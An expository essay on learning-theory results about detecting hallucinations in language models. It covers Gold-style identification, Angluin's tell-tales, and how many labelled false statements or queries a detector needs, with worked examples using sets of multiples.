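# How much negative data is needed to detect hallucinations, and what changes when some errors are tolerated

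## What is the problem, and which questions were left open?

Large language models can write fluent falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. An obvious remedy is a detector, a second program that examines the model and reports whether it hallucinates. Evaluations published in 2024 found that language models used as detectors were much worse than people at spotting hallucinations, and that they usually needed reliable outside feedback, such as expert labels, to improve. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether better models would remove this difficulty or whether it is inherent in the task.

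Their answer is that reliable detection is impossible in most settings if a detector learns only from true statements, but always possible eventually if it also sees false statements labeled as false. Most of the open problems come from the limits of this second result. It does not establish how many false statements are needed, it assumes every label is correct, and it treats a model that can produce a single false statement the same as one that is wrong half the time.

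### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues set the problem up as a game between a detector and an opponent. It starts from a countable set of statements, meaning one that could in principle be written out as a list, such as all finite English sentences. The set of all the true statements is the target language, K. The word "language" comes from the 1960s, when this branch of theory dealt with grammars, but here it just means a set. The detector is not given K. It is given a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, called the collection, which is guaranteed to contain K. One can think of each candidate as a possible world that determines which statements are true.

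The model under test is also represented by a set, the output set G, which contains every statement the model can produce. A hallucination is a statement in G that is not in K. The model is clean if every statement in G is also in K (G ⊆ K), and otherwise it hallucinates. G need not match any of the candidates.

The opponent picks K from the collection, picks G, and picks an enumeration of K, which is an endless sequence of K's members that may contain repeats but must eventually include every member. At each step the detector receives the next statement in the sequence as a positive example, meaning a statement shown as belonging to K. It can then make finitely many membership queries, which are questions of the form "is statement x in this set?", about G or any candidate in the collection. It cannot query K directly because it does not know which candidate is K. Then it outputs a verdict,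 1 for "clean" or 0 for "hallucinates", and moves to the next step without being told whether the verdict was right.

The paper's example uses the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on as statements. Let Lᵢ be the set of all multiples of i, so that L₁ contains every number, L₂ the even numbers, and L₃ the numbers 3, 6, 9 and so on. The opponent chooses K = L₂, so the even numbers count as true, and the detector might receive 12, then 20, then 8, then 6. If G = L₄, the model produces only multiples of 4, which are all even, so it doesn't hallucinate. If G = L₃, the model produces true statements such as 6 and 12, but also hallucinations such as 3, 9 and 15.

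The detector answers one yes-or-no question about the whole model G, and a single bad statement is enough to make the answer "hallucinates". It does not flag individual bad answers, which is what most people would want from a commercial product. A model that outputs all multiples of 4 and also the number 3 has one hallucination in an infinite output, while every second member of L₃ is odd and therefore false. The correct verdict for both models is 0.

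### What "in the limit" promises

Detection in the limit means that after some finite step t*, the detector's verdict is always correct, that is, 1 if G ⊆ K and 0 if not. Nothing signals when t* has been reached. A collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector achieves this for every K in the collection, every G and every enumeration of K. The detector can be wrong at first and switch its verdict any finite number of times. It fails only if it settles on the wrong verdict or never stops switching.

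This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and believes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't. Her belief will eventually be correct and stay correct. If every raven she will ever see is black, she is right from the start, and if one is not, she corrects herself when she sees it. But even after ten thousand black ravens, she cannot be certain that her current belief is final. The entry uses William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth.

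It is also impossible to fix in advance how many true examples a detector needs before its answer is always correct. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows this for a related task with only two candidates, and the example carries over to detection. Let the collection contain only L₁, all numbers, and L₂, the even numbers, and let the model produce every number. If a million examples were supposed to be enough, the opponent could present a million even numbers. The answer "clean" would then be wrong if K is L₂, because the model also produces odd numbers, and "hallucinates" would be wrong if K is L₁, because the odd numbers may still be to come. The same argument works for any other fixed number of examples. Detection in the limit is still easy for this model, since the detector can answer "hallucinates" until the first odd number appears and "clean" from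 then on.

### Two older games

The detection game derives from a game called identification, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. Identification involves no model to test. A learner receives information about K piece by piece and has to name K. It identifies K in the limit if, after some finite but unannounced step, it always names K correctly. Gold compared two kinds of information. According to his abstract, no learner can identify even the class of regular languages (the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise) from a "text", which supplies only true examples. A learner can identify the far larger class of context-sensitive languages from an "informant", which reports for every string whether it belongs to K. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify from true examples. Each candidate L in the collection needs a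 "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L such that no candidate containing all of them is a strict subset of L. Very few collections meet this condition.

The other precursor is generation, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced. The algorithm sees true examples, as in Gold's "text", but instead of naming K, it only has to keep producing unseen members of K from some finite step on. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. The multiples show why this is much easier than naming K. An algorithm that has seen only 12 can safely output 24, 36 and 48, because every candidate that contains 12 also contains those numbers. It doesn't need to find out whether K is L₂ or L₆. However, it loses breadth. If K is the even numbers, the multiples of 12 make up only a sixth of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has the same weakness and may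 end up generating from an ever sparser part of K.

### The two theorems

In their first theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with true examples only, a countable collection allows detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit. Angluin's demanding condition therefore applies to detection too, even though a detector only has to answer one yes-or-no question while an identifier has to name the whole of K. For some collections, therefore, an algorithm can eventually generate only true outputs, but no detector that learns from the same kind of data can reliably tell clean models from hallucinating ones.

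The paper wrongly remarks that no detector exists for the collection of multiples. This error in the illustration doesn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead a reader about how far the theorem reaches. A detector can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen so far. For the sequence 12, 20, 8, 6 this gives 12, 4, 4, 2, and it stays at 2 because every later number is even. The same procedure finds i whenever K = Lᵢ, so the collection is identifiable, and by the theorem it allows detection too. (In Angluin's terms, the single number i is a tell-tale for Lᵢ, because any candidate that contains i contains all its multiples.) The remark may have arisen because L₁ is compatible with every possible sequence of examples, so a learner who only crosses out refuted candidates never gets down to one. But the learner can pick the smallest remaining candidate.

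Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a collection on which every identifier fails, and therefore every detector of this kind fails too. It consists of evenly spaced sets of integers, some starting at a given number and continuing upwards forever, others extending forever in both directions.

In the second theorem, the opponent presents a labelled enumeration instead of an enumeration of K. This sequence eventually shows every statement, each marked true or false. With this data, detection in the limit is possible for every countable collection, without a condition like Angluin's.

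Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for expert feedback, and in particular for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it further. The support is rather indirect, because their theorem concerns an external detector applied to a fixed set G, whereas human feedback changes the model. The two theorems do establish that, within the game, labelled false statements can provide information that no number of true statements can replace.

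### Negative examples and counterexamples

A negative example is a statement that the detector is told lies outside K. A counterexample is a negative example that the model produces. Much of the argument about how many false statements a detector needs depends on this distinction.

Suppose K is again L₂, the even numbers, and the model has G = L₃. The opponent shows the number 5, marked false. The detector checks whether 5 is in G and finds that it is not, so 5 is a negative example but proves nothing against this model. The same is true of 7, 11 and 13. Then the opponent shows 9, also marked false. The model does produce 9, so 9 is a counterexample, and if the label is right, no later evidence can clear the model. If instead G = L₄, there are infinitely many negative examples, namely all the odd numbers, but none of them is a counterexample. After a thousand harmless negatives, the detector's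 verdict of "clean" may well be right, but the next statement could still overturn it, just as the next raven could overturn the ornithologist's conclusion after ten thousand black ones.

Negative examples that the model never produces can still help indirectly, by ruling out candidates. The label on 5 eliminates L₁ and L₅, the only sets of multiples that contain 5. If L₁ and L₂ had been the only candidates, this label would prove that K = L₂. The detector could then query the model, find that it produces 3, and conclude that it hallucinates, even without a label on 3.

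### What the game leaves out

Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. The model takes no prompts and has one fixed set of outputs, whereas a real system answers questions and may be accurate on some but not others. They think the results would extend to prompts, but leave this to later work. Every statement is either true or false, never half-true or disputed. The detector has unlimited computing power and, because only its behavior in the limit counts, unlimited time. The training data contain no errors. The opponent chooses the order of the examples, whereas a statistician would assume they are drawn at random, but according to the paper the results carry over to random data.

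They argue that such assumptions make the detector's task easier, so an impossibility proved under them should apply even more strongly in practice. This is persuasive for most of the assumptions, but less so for the standard of success, which is very strict. One detector has to handle every K in the collection and every possible G, and must catch even a single false statement in an infinite output. An engineer who could tolerate a few errors, or who knew something about the kind of model being tested, might have an easier problem than the one the first theorem shows to be unsolvable.

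The second theorem cannot be defended in the same way, because its guarantee relies on perfect labels and unlimited time and may not hold without them. The guarantee also relies on the detector always getting a correct answer when it queries G. But a real model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so somebody has to decide how improbable a statement must be before it counts as one the model does not produce.

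### The open questions

The paper's conclusion lists five directions for further work: how much negative data reliable detection requires, how much computation it takes, whether it still works with noisy negative examples, what forms of feedback other than explicit labels could do, and whether it is possible to detect only that the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c > 0. The following sections cover the amount of negative data, the noise and the density threshold. They discuss computation and other forms of feedback only where relevant to one of those three.

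The amount of negative data needed matters because expert labels cost money, and a guarantee that holds "after some finite step" could require ten labels or ten trillion. The two-candidate example suggests that the amount probably depends on whether an opponent chooses the order of the data or the order is random.

Noise matters because people who label statements make mistakes. If one counterexample is enough to flag a model as hallucinating, then one true statement wrongly labeled false may be enough to permanently flag a model that doesn't hallucinate.

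Karbasi and colleagues take the notion of density, roughly the share of the model's outputs that are false, from Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei's work on language generation. Density would distinguish the model that produces the multiples of 4 and a stray 3 from the model that produces all the multiples of 3. Karbasi and colleagues call detection above a threshold a more relaxed task. It is less obvious that the task is also easier, because a single counterexample is conclusive in the original game but gives almost no information about the share of false outputs.

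## Why do true statements alone fail, and why do labelled false ones help?

The first theorem shows that, given only true statements, a detector can find hallucinations if and only if a learner can name K from the same data. Detection therefore fails for many quite simple collections, because Gold and Angluin had already shown that no learner can name K for them. Karbasi and colleagues prove each direction of the theorem by taking either the learner or the detector as given and building the other around it.

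### Building a detector from an identifier

Suppose some identifier works for the collection, so that from some step on its guess is always K. The detector fixes a list x₁, x₂, x₃, … of all statements, true and false. At step t, it gives the identifier the examples so far and gets back a guess at K. It then checks whether the model produces any of the first t statements on the list that are outside the guessed set. If so, the detector outputs "hallucinates". Otherwise it outputs "clean".

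Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector no longer flags a clean model, because every statement in that model's G is also in K. If the model does hallucinate, suppose its first hallucination on the list is at position 5,000. Once t has reached 5,000 and the identifier has settled, the detector finds this statement at every step and correctly reports that the model hallucinates.

Early verdicts can be wrong in both directions. Suppose, in the multiples example, that K = L₂ and the identifier guesses by computing the greatest common divisor. The model is clean, with G = L₄, and the opponent begins by showing 12 four times. The identifier guesses L₁₂. At step 4 the detector finds that the model produces 4, which is not a multiple of 12, and wrongly answers "hallucinates". When 20 arrives, the guess changes to L₄ and the detector stops answering "hallucinates".

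### Building an identifier from a detector

The obvious way to identify K is to rule out every candidate that lacks one of the examples. This rules out any candidate missing a member of K, because that member eventually appears as an example. But it never rules out a strict superset of K, which contains all of K and something more, because the superset contains every true example too.

Karbasi and colleagues use the detector to remove the supersets by treating each candidate as if it were a model. If Lᵢ is a strict superset of K, a model with output set Lᵢ would hallucinate, and a working detector would eventually detect this. The identifier can run this test because it is allowed to query every candidate, so it can answer any query the detector makes about the supposed model.

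At step t, the identifier takes the first t candidates and keeps those that contain every example so far. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each and names the first candidate on the list that the detector clears. (If the detector clears none, it names L₁ for the time being.)

This works because only finitely many candidates come before L_z, the first appearance of K on the list. Each of them either lacks a member of K, so the examples eventually eliminate it, or is a strict superset of K, so the detector eventually rejects it for good. L_z always contains the examples, and the detector eventually accepts it for good. Once this has happened and the earlier candidates are all gone, the identifier names L_z every time.

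The order of the list matters because the identifier always picks the first survivor. Infinitely many candidates may come after L_z, and there may be no step by which the detector has judged all of them correctly, but mistakes about these later candidates don't affect the identifier's choice once it has reached L_z.

The proof runs the detector only on sets from the collection, so a guarantee that the model's output set is in the collection does not by itself make detection possible.

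### Tell-tale sets

Angluin's condition, that every candidate has a tell-tale, therefore determines which collections allow detection. A finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ is a tell-tale for Lᵢ if no candidate Lⱼ satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ. Once all of Tᵢ has appeared among the examples, no candidate strictly inside Lᵢ can still be K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, describe the condition as a safeguard against over-generalization. The examples will eventually refute a guess that is too small, but may never refute one that is too large.

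An identifier given the tell-tales can output the first candidate that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared in full. Suppose a wrong candidate L comes before K on the list. If L lacks a member of K, L is ruled out once that member appears. If L is a strict superset of K, then K cannot contain all of L's tell-tale, because the definition forbids a smaller candidate that does. Part of L's tell-tale therefore never appears, so the identifier never outputs L. K's own tell-tale is finite, so all of it eventually appears.

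This assumes that the identifier can obtain the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that the learner needs a procedure that lists them, not just a guarantee that they exist. Karbasi and colleagues put no limits on computing power, so this requirement matters little in their game, but it would matter for an actual program.

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a simple test by Angluin, called finite thickness. A learner can identify a collection if every statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. The multiples pass this test. For example, 12 belongs only to L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₆ and L₁₂. Other collections are much harder to judge, such as those described by patterns. The pattern "xbx" describes all the strings obtained by replacing each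 x with the same string. Angluin proved that a learner can identify such sets if x is never empty. The case where x may be empty remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that no learner can identify these sets for alphabets of several sizes.

### A collection that defeats every detector

The simplest collection that fails consists of every finite set of natural numbers together with N, the set of all natural numbers. The finite sets alone can be learned, since each one is its own tell-tale and a learner can just name the set of numbers it has seen so far. Adding N makes the collection impossible to learn, because N has no tell-tale. Any finite set T proposed as one is itself a candidate that contains all of T and is strictly smaller than N.

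We can show that a detector fails on this collection without using identification. The argument adapts Gold's proof for learners, which Johnson (2004) restates in simple terms in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. Let the model produce every number, so G = N. The model then hallucinates if K is finite, but not if K = N.

The opponent shows the number 1 repeatedly. This is a legitimate enumeration of {1}, so a working detector must eventually answer "hallucinates". The opponent then switches to repeating 2. The detector may change its answer to "clean" when 2 arrives, but the examples now fit {1, 2}, so it must eventually answer "hallucinates" again. The opponent then moves on to 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops answering "hallucinates" for good, the opponent repeats the current number forever, so K is finite and the detector is wrong. Otherwise, every number eventually appears,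 so K is N and the model was clean all along, but the detector answered "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

The individual sets in this example are very simple. Johnson criticizes several writers who took Gold's theorem to be about languages with complicated rules. A collection is unlearnable because of how its languages are nested inside one another. An infinite collection in which no two languages share a sentence is trivial to learn, however complex each language is. Detecting hallucinations is likewise hard because the detector has to work without being given K, which could be any of several nested sets. Given K, it could search G for statements outside K, even if K were very complicated.

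Gold's theorem still applies if a detector treats absence as evidence and judges a statement probably false because it has not appeared in a huge body of true text. Some philosophers suggested a similar strategy for children, who might predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as a correction. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those that use such strategies. In the game above, the opponent waits for the detector to answer "hallucinates", and a detector will do so if it sees a thousand examples without 2 and decides that 2 will never appear.

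### The proof for labelled statements

With labelled data, the proof is short. At each step, the detector checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false so far. It outputs "hallucinates" if so and "clean" if not. If G ⊆ K, no statement labelled false is in G, so the detector outputs "clean" at every step. If G contains a hallucination x, the labelled enumeration reaches x after finitely many steps and marks it false, and the detector outputs "hallucinates" from that point on.

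The paper prints a slightly different rule, which doesn't work. It compares every label with the model's output set and reports a hallucination at any mismatch, even when the mismatch is a true statement that the model doesn't produce. If K = L₂ and G = L₄, the number 2 will arrive labelled true, but the model doesn't produce it, so the printed rule reports a hallucination even though the model has none. In effect, it tests whether G equals K instead of whether G lies inside K. Ignoring the statements labelled true fixes the rule, and the theorem still holds.

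The repaired rule does not use positive examples, so the detector would do just as well if the opponent left out every true statement. The rule also does not use the collection of possible worlds, so the guarantee holds for any set K, which is more than the theorem claims. Identifying K from labelled data still requires a list of candidates, so detection and identification are no longer equally demanding once labels are available.

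The detector in this proof is closer to a checklist than to a trained classifier, because it never generalizes from the label on one statement to another statement. Its initial output is that the model does not hallucinate, and that output changes at most once.

The first counterexample can also take arbitrarily long to appear. Let K be the even numbers, and let the model produce the multiples of 4 and the number 3. The opponent can label any finite number of other examples before 3, and the detector will answer "clean" until 3 is labelled.

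### What a false label adds

Labels defeat the opponent's trick by removing an ambiguity. While the opponent was repeating 1, the absence of 2 could mean either that 2 was false or that it had not been listed yet. A labelled enumeration must eventually include 2 whether it is true or false. If 2 is marked false, the detector can immediately classify a model that produces every number as hallucinating.

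True statements alone are enough in some cases, including one that Karbasi and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that statements come in pairs, p and "it is not the case that p", and that every candidate contains exactly one statement from each pair. If p is false, its denial is true, so an enumeration of K must eventually include the denial. The detector can then check whether the model produces p. This works for any collection of such candidates. In Angluin's terms, no candidate can be a strict subset of another, because the larger one would have to contain both a statement and its denial.

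This narrows what the first theorem implies about facts but does not contradict it, since a collection of this kind meets Angluin's condition. Karbasi and colleagues suggest thinking of the candidates as worlds that determine which statements are accurate, and in such a world one would expect the denial of a false statement to be true. In practice, however, people seldom write denials down. A large body of text will mention many times that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but rarely that Perth is not. Some kinds of output have no denials at all. No grammatical sentence rules out an ungrammatical one, so the impossibility result applies there without this qualification.

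Other kinds of information might take the place of labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues added computational traces to Gold's model and obtained identifiability across the Chomsky hierarchy. The traces are records of how a machine that accepts the language works through its input, and the hierarchy is the standard ranking of languages by the power of the machine needed to recognize them. Since an identifier can always be turned into a detector that uses the same data, records of why a statement is true might help where true statements alone do not. The detector needs some information about what is false, and labels are the most direct way to provide it, but Karbasi and colleagues go too far in calling expert feedback, and negative examples in particular, "critical and fundamentally necessary".

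### How much a guarantee in the limit is worth

Johnson's main complaint about Gold's theorem is that success in the limit has little to do with learning in real life. When psychologists call a language learnable, he says, they mean roughly that almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings will acquire it, or something close enough to it, between the ages of one and five. One estimate he cites is that this takes about 4.28 million sentences. Gold's criterion is stricter in that it requires success on every possible sequence of examples, however strange, but looser in that the time needed can vary from sequence to sequence with no upper limit. Psychologists want a single time limit that works for all normal sequences.

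Neither standard implies the other. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculators still work well because the truths they cannot compute never come up in ordinary use.

Like the psychologist, someone building a hallucination detector wants it to work on typical data, within a budget, and can accept occasional mistakes. Neither the first theorem's impossibility result nor the second's positive result settles whether this can be done. Karbasi and colleagues partly address the question by claiming that their results also hold for randomly generated data, but they refer to the techniques of Kalavasis and colleagues instead of writing out a proof. If they are right, the impossibility result doesn't depend on an opponent who arranges the examples maliciously, though it still assumes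 unlimited time and requires the detector to eventually stop making errors.

Another short argument, which isn't in the paper, shows that detection can be possible in the limit but impractical. Real models have a maximum answer length, so their output sets are finite, and for finite G, true statements alone are enough with any collection. At step t, the detector looks for the model's outputs among the first t statements on its list and answers "hallucinates" unless every output it has found has also appeared among the true examples. If the model is clean, all of its finitely many outputs eventually appear among those examples, whereas a hallucination never does. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to models with a length limit, but the detector has to wait until the data have confirmed everything the model could produce.

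The paper's argument that its simplifications favour the detector justifies them only for the negative result. The second theorem shows that some detector succeeds when it has all of these advantages, but leaves open what happens when one is missing. If only the label on the number 3 is removed, the detector will never flag a model that produces the multiples of 4 and also 3.

The second theorem applies more widely because its assumptions make the game harder for the detector. The opponent can choose the order of the labelled statements and any output set, so the theorem also covers easier orders and better-behaved models.

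### Does the theorem support human feedback?

Karbasi and colleagues use the second theorem to support reinforcement learning from human feedback. The most serious problem with this is that the theorem assumes every statement eventually gets a label, while people in any feedback programme label only a finite number of answers. If the model can produce infinitely many statements, almost all of them remain unlabelled, and the proof does not cover those.

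The assumption is stronger than the proof needs, which helps their case somewhat. To catch a hallucinating model, the detector needs a label on only one of its hallucinations. Raters could therefore label only the model's outputs, which is roughly what feedback programmes do. They would still have to continue until they found a hallucination, and if the model never hallucinates, they would never know when to stop.

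The feedback also differs in form, because raters in the usual version of the method compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. Both answers may be true or both false, so a preference is not the kind of label the theorem uses. Old labels remain useful after feedback changes the model, because K has not changed and the detector can check the new model against them. But a "clean" verdict on the old model doesn't apply to the new one.

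The paper cites two works here, a DeepMind page on the mathematics system AlphaProof and a paper called *Formal mathematical reasoning*. Formal mathematics fits the theorem much better than human ratings do. A computer program can check any proof that a model writes and mark it valid or invalid, at little cost and practically without error, and it can keep doing so indefinitely. Most questions that people ask language models have no such checker.

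Experiments, some of which Karbasi and colleagues cite, provide better evidence for human feedback. In these experiments, detectors improved after training on sentences that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Those detectors are useful because they judge sentences that nobody has labelled. The detector in the proof never does this, so the theorem cannot explain why the trained detectors work or how many labels they need.

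## How many negative examples are needed when the data come in any order?

The detector that Karbasi and colleagues use with labelled data needs only one counterexample, but the opponent can put any finite number of other labelled examples before it. No detector can guarantee a correct verdict after a fixed number of negative examples.

### Why no fixed number is enough

The proof isn't in their paper, but it resembles the two-candidate argument that no fixed number of true examples is enough. Let one candidate be the even numbers and the other be the even numbers and 3, and let the model produce the multiples of 4 and also 3. The model hallucinates if K is the first candidate but not if K is the second. Suppose some detector were always right after a million negative examples. The opponent labels a million odd numbers false, beginning with 5, 7 and 9. These labels are correct whichever candidate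 is K, so the detector gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The same argument rules out any larger number.

In this example, the detector would avoid the difficulty if it could choose which statement gets a label, because it would choose 3. In general, if there are m candidates, it can find K with at most m − 1 labels. It repeatedly asks for the label of a statement on which two remaining candidates disagree, and each label eliminates at least one of the two.

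Even so, finding K doesn't limit how long a correct verdict can take. Suppose the detector is told at the start that K is the even numbers, which is as good as having every label. The model produces the multiples of 4 and perhaps one odd number. The detector can check whether the model produces 1, 3, 5 and so on, but it can check only finitely many numbers before each verdict. If its verdict is guaranteed to be correct by step 1,000, the opponent can work out which odd numbers it would check by then if the model were clean, and add a different odd number to the model. The detector gets the same answers as it would from the clean model, so its verdict at step 1,000 is "clean", which is wrong.

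More labels can therefore remove uncertainty about K, but not about G. One exception is when K is known and leaves out only, say, ten statements, because ten queries to the model are then enough for a final verdict. Another is when something is already known about what the model can produce.

We can still measure the wait using a fixed list of all statements. Let p be the position of the model's first hallucination in that list. If the labels arrive in list order, the detector detects the hallucination at label p. In any other order, it detects a hallucination by the time the first p statements in the list have all been labeled, however many other labels have arrived by then.

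### Coverage matters more than quantity

Infinitely many negative examples can be useless if they are all about statements that don't help decide whether the model hallucinates. The following example is not from the literature. Let K consist of a set A of even numbers and a set B of odd numbers. A is either all the even numbers or finitely many of them, B is either all the odd numbers or finitely many of them, and every combination is a candidate for K. The candidates still form a list, because there are only countably many finite sets of numbers. The model produces exactly the odd numbers, so it hallucinates exactly when B is finite.

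Take A = {2}. The opponent labels every even number in turn, 2 as true and 4, 6, 8 and so on as false. In between, it shows true odd numbers but never a false one. The detector receives infinitely many correct negative examples, but the labels on the even numbers are the same whatever B is, so it can learn about B only from true examples. The opponent can then use the same trick as on the finite sets and N, this time with the odd numbers, though the trick would fail if it had to label a single false odd number.

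A detector can also fail when it has correct labels for every statement but one. Suppose the candidates are N and every set formed by removing one number from N. If K is N without 7, the only negative example is 7, so an opponent that labels every number except 7 gives the detector only true examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* mentions this collection as one that no learner can identify from true examples alone. N has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits a candidate that lacks some other number. By the first theorem, no detector can succeed either.

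*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2026) shows that generation can be equally fragile when true examples are missing. For some collections, an algorithm can generate in the limit if it sees all of K, but no algorithm can if the opponent may leave out one string. Algorithms that meet the stricter standard of non-uniform generation don't have this problem. Under that standard, the step from which every output is correct may depend on K but not on the order of the examples. The algorithm must therefore be right after a fixed number of examples, whichever ones they are and whatever comes later, so it still works if the opponent leaves out infinitely many strings, provided infinitely many remain.

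Learning theorists studied what a learner can do with only some negative data long before large language models existed. Motoki studied the question in 1991, as did Baliga, Case and Jain in 1995. Jain and Kinber studied negative counterexamples between 2004 and 2008. This work concerns identification, but it is also relevant to detection because any identifier can be turned into a detector that uses the same data.

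A detector would need only one reply from a teacher who gives counterexamples to its guesses. Suppose the teacher looks at any set the detector submits and points out one false member if there is one. The detector could submit G itself, and the reply would show whether G contains anything false, but the teacher would then have done the detector's job.

### One guaranteed negative or many questions

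A single negative example can make detection possible. With true examples alone, no detector succeeds on the collection made up of N and every finite set. But if the opponent must eventually show at least one false statement, marked as such, whenever one exists, detection becomes possible for every model. This follows from a simple argument that isn't in the published papers.

Until a negative example arrives, the detector assumes that K = N and answers "clean". If K is N, this is always right. If K is finite, a negative example arrives after finitely many steps and rules out N. From then on, the detector uses the set of true examples seen so far as its guess at K and looks for model outputs outside the guess, as in the first theorem. Since K is finite, the guess eventually equals K and stays there. The negative example doesn't have to be a counterexample. If K = {1, 2, 3} and the model produces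 only 2 and 3, a negative label on 50 still shows that K is finite, even though the model never produces 50.

Suppose instead that the detector gets no negative example but can query K itself, with questions such as "is 17 in K?". (In the original game it can query only G and the candidates.) Even ten thousand of these queries, made at any time, are not enough, although they seem much more helpful than one label chosen by the opponent.

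To see why, suppose the model produces every number. The opponent starts by repeating 1. Whenever the detector asks about a number, the opponent answers "yes" and adds that number to the set it is repeating. Every "yes" is truthful because K contains every number the opponent adds. Whenever the detector answers "hallucinates", the opponent also adds the smallest number it has not yet shown, as in the game without questions. Eventually the detector uses up its questions or stops asking them, and it then fails as it does in that game.

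The rule about negatives helps more than an answer about one number because it covers every number at once. Under the rule, if no negative example ever appears, every number is true. A "yes" to a question about 17 gives the detector information only about 17.

Bai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for generation. If an algorithm can generate in the limit with at most i questions about K, then another algorithm can do so with no questions. The second algorithm reruns the first from the beginning at every step and supplies the answer to each question itself, "yes" if the string has appeared among the examples and "no" if it hasn't.

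Some of these made-up answers will be wrong at first. Each wrong answer is a "no" that should have been a "yes", and it is corrected when the string appears. The correction may change which questions the first algorithm asks next. Bai and colleagues prove that these changes eventually stop. They treat each run's answers as a path through a tree that branches at every question, and show that the path can only move through the tree in one direction. With ten questions the tree has 2,047 points, so the answers can change at most 2,046 times. After the last change they are all correct, and the rerun matches what the first algorithm would have done with real answers.

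This proof doesn't depend on the output being a string, so it also works for verdicts, although the paper doesn't discuss detection. During the rerun, the detector's queries about G can still go to the model, and its queries about the candidates can still go to the collection. A fixed number of questions about K therefore never makes detection possible for a collection where it is impossible from true examples alone.

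### Unlimited questions

If the detector can make one query about K at every step, it can check the statements on its list in order. This gives it a labelled enumeration, which makes detection possible for every countable collection. A detector that makes queries only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also succeeds in the limit, because it still reaches every statement eventually.

If the learner chooses the questions, the opponent also can't prolong the wait by delaying a label. Bai and colleagues show this for identification. Their learner asks about every statement in turn and names the first candidate that fits all the examples and answers so far. In the collection of multiples, if K = L₆, the learner has asked about the numbers 1 to 6 by the sixth step. The number 1 rules out L₁, 2 rules out L₂, and so on up to L₅. The learner therefore names L₆ from the sixth step onwards, whatever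 the order of the true examples. A detector that asks questions this way catches a hallucinating model by step p, where p is again the position of the first hallucination. The opponent can still make the wait long by choosing a model whose first hallucination is far down the list.

For generation, Bai and colleagues prove that unlimited questions make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. One example, which combines two of their results, uses two families of languages. The first contains every set of integers that includes all the integers from some point upwards, and the second contains every set of integers that includes all the negative integers. Each family is easy on its own, since an algorithm can output 0, 1, 2, … for the first and −1, −2, −3, … for the second. But if K may come from either family, no algorithm can generate in the limit from true examples alone.

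If the algorithm can ask questions, it can start with −1, −2, −3 and so on, and ask whether each number is in K before outputting it. If every answer is "yes", it continues forever without a mistake. If one answer is "no", K is not in the second family, and the algorithm switches to 0, 1, 2, …, which eventually reaches the part of K without gaps. In both cases it skips numbers that the opponent has already shown. As in detection, one negative answer is enough, but no fixed number of questions is guaranteed to find one.

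Both of these families are uncountable, meaning that no list could contain all their languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that generation in the limit is always possible for countable collections of infinite languages, so unlimited questions cannot make it possible for any more of them. Since the detection game uses only countable collections, questions matter much more there for detection and identification than for generation.

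### Questions when there is a deadline

A single question can make a difference if the algorithm has to succeed by a fixed point. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) studied this for uniform generation, where the algorithm must generate correctly once it has seen a certain number of different examples. That number may depend on the collection but not on K or on the order of the examples.

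One example divides the positive whole numbers into larger and larger blocks, such as {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each candidate contains one block and either all the even negative numbers or all the odd ones. The opponent can begin by showing a whole block. The two remaining candidates share only that block, so any new output might be wrong. Since the blocks grow without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough. But if the algorithm can ask whether −2 is in K, the correct candidate, the answer shows which negative numbers are safe to output.

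This is consistent with the result that finitely many questions add nothing to generation in the limit. Without a question, the algorithm can wait for the first negative number, which is certain to appear, although the opponent can delay it beyond any deadline.

Charikar and Pabbaraju show that uniform generation with one question per step is possible exactly when the collection's Generation-Feedback dimension is finite. To define this dimension, they imagine an opponent who tries to leave the algorithm with no safe output, which happens when the candidates that fit all the examples and answers so far have no unseen string in common. The dimension is the largest number d for which the opponent can force this after showing at least d different examples, whatever the algorithm asks. If there is no largest number, the dimension is infinite. When the dimension is finite, d + 1 different examples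 are enough.

The paper's example of an infinite dimension is the collection of all sets of integers that leave out one or two integers. The opponent answers "yes" to the algorithm's early questions and shows those numbers as examples. After arbitrarily many examples, it answers "no" to a question about a new number. This reveals one missing number, but any other unseen number might be missing too, so the algorithm can't safely output any of them. If its last question is instead about a number already shown, the answer is "yes" and the algorithm learns nothing new. So even a negative example doesn't help it meet a deadline in this case. Without a deadline the task is easy, because an algorithm that works outwards through 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on will eventually get past the missing integers.

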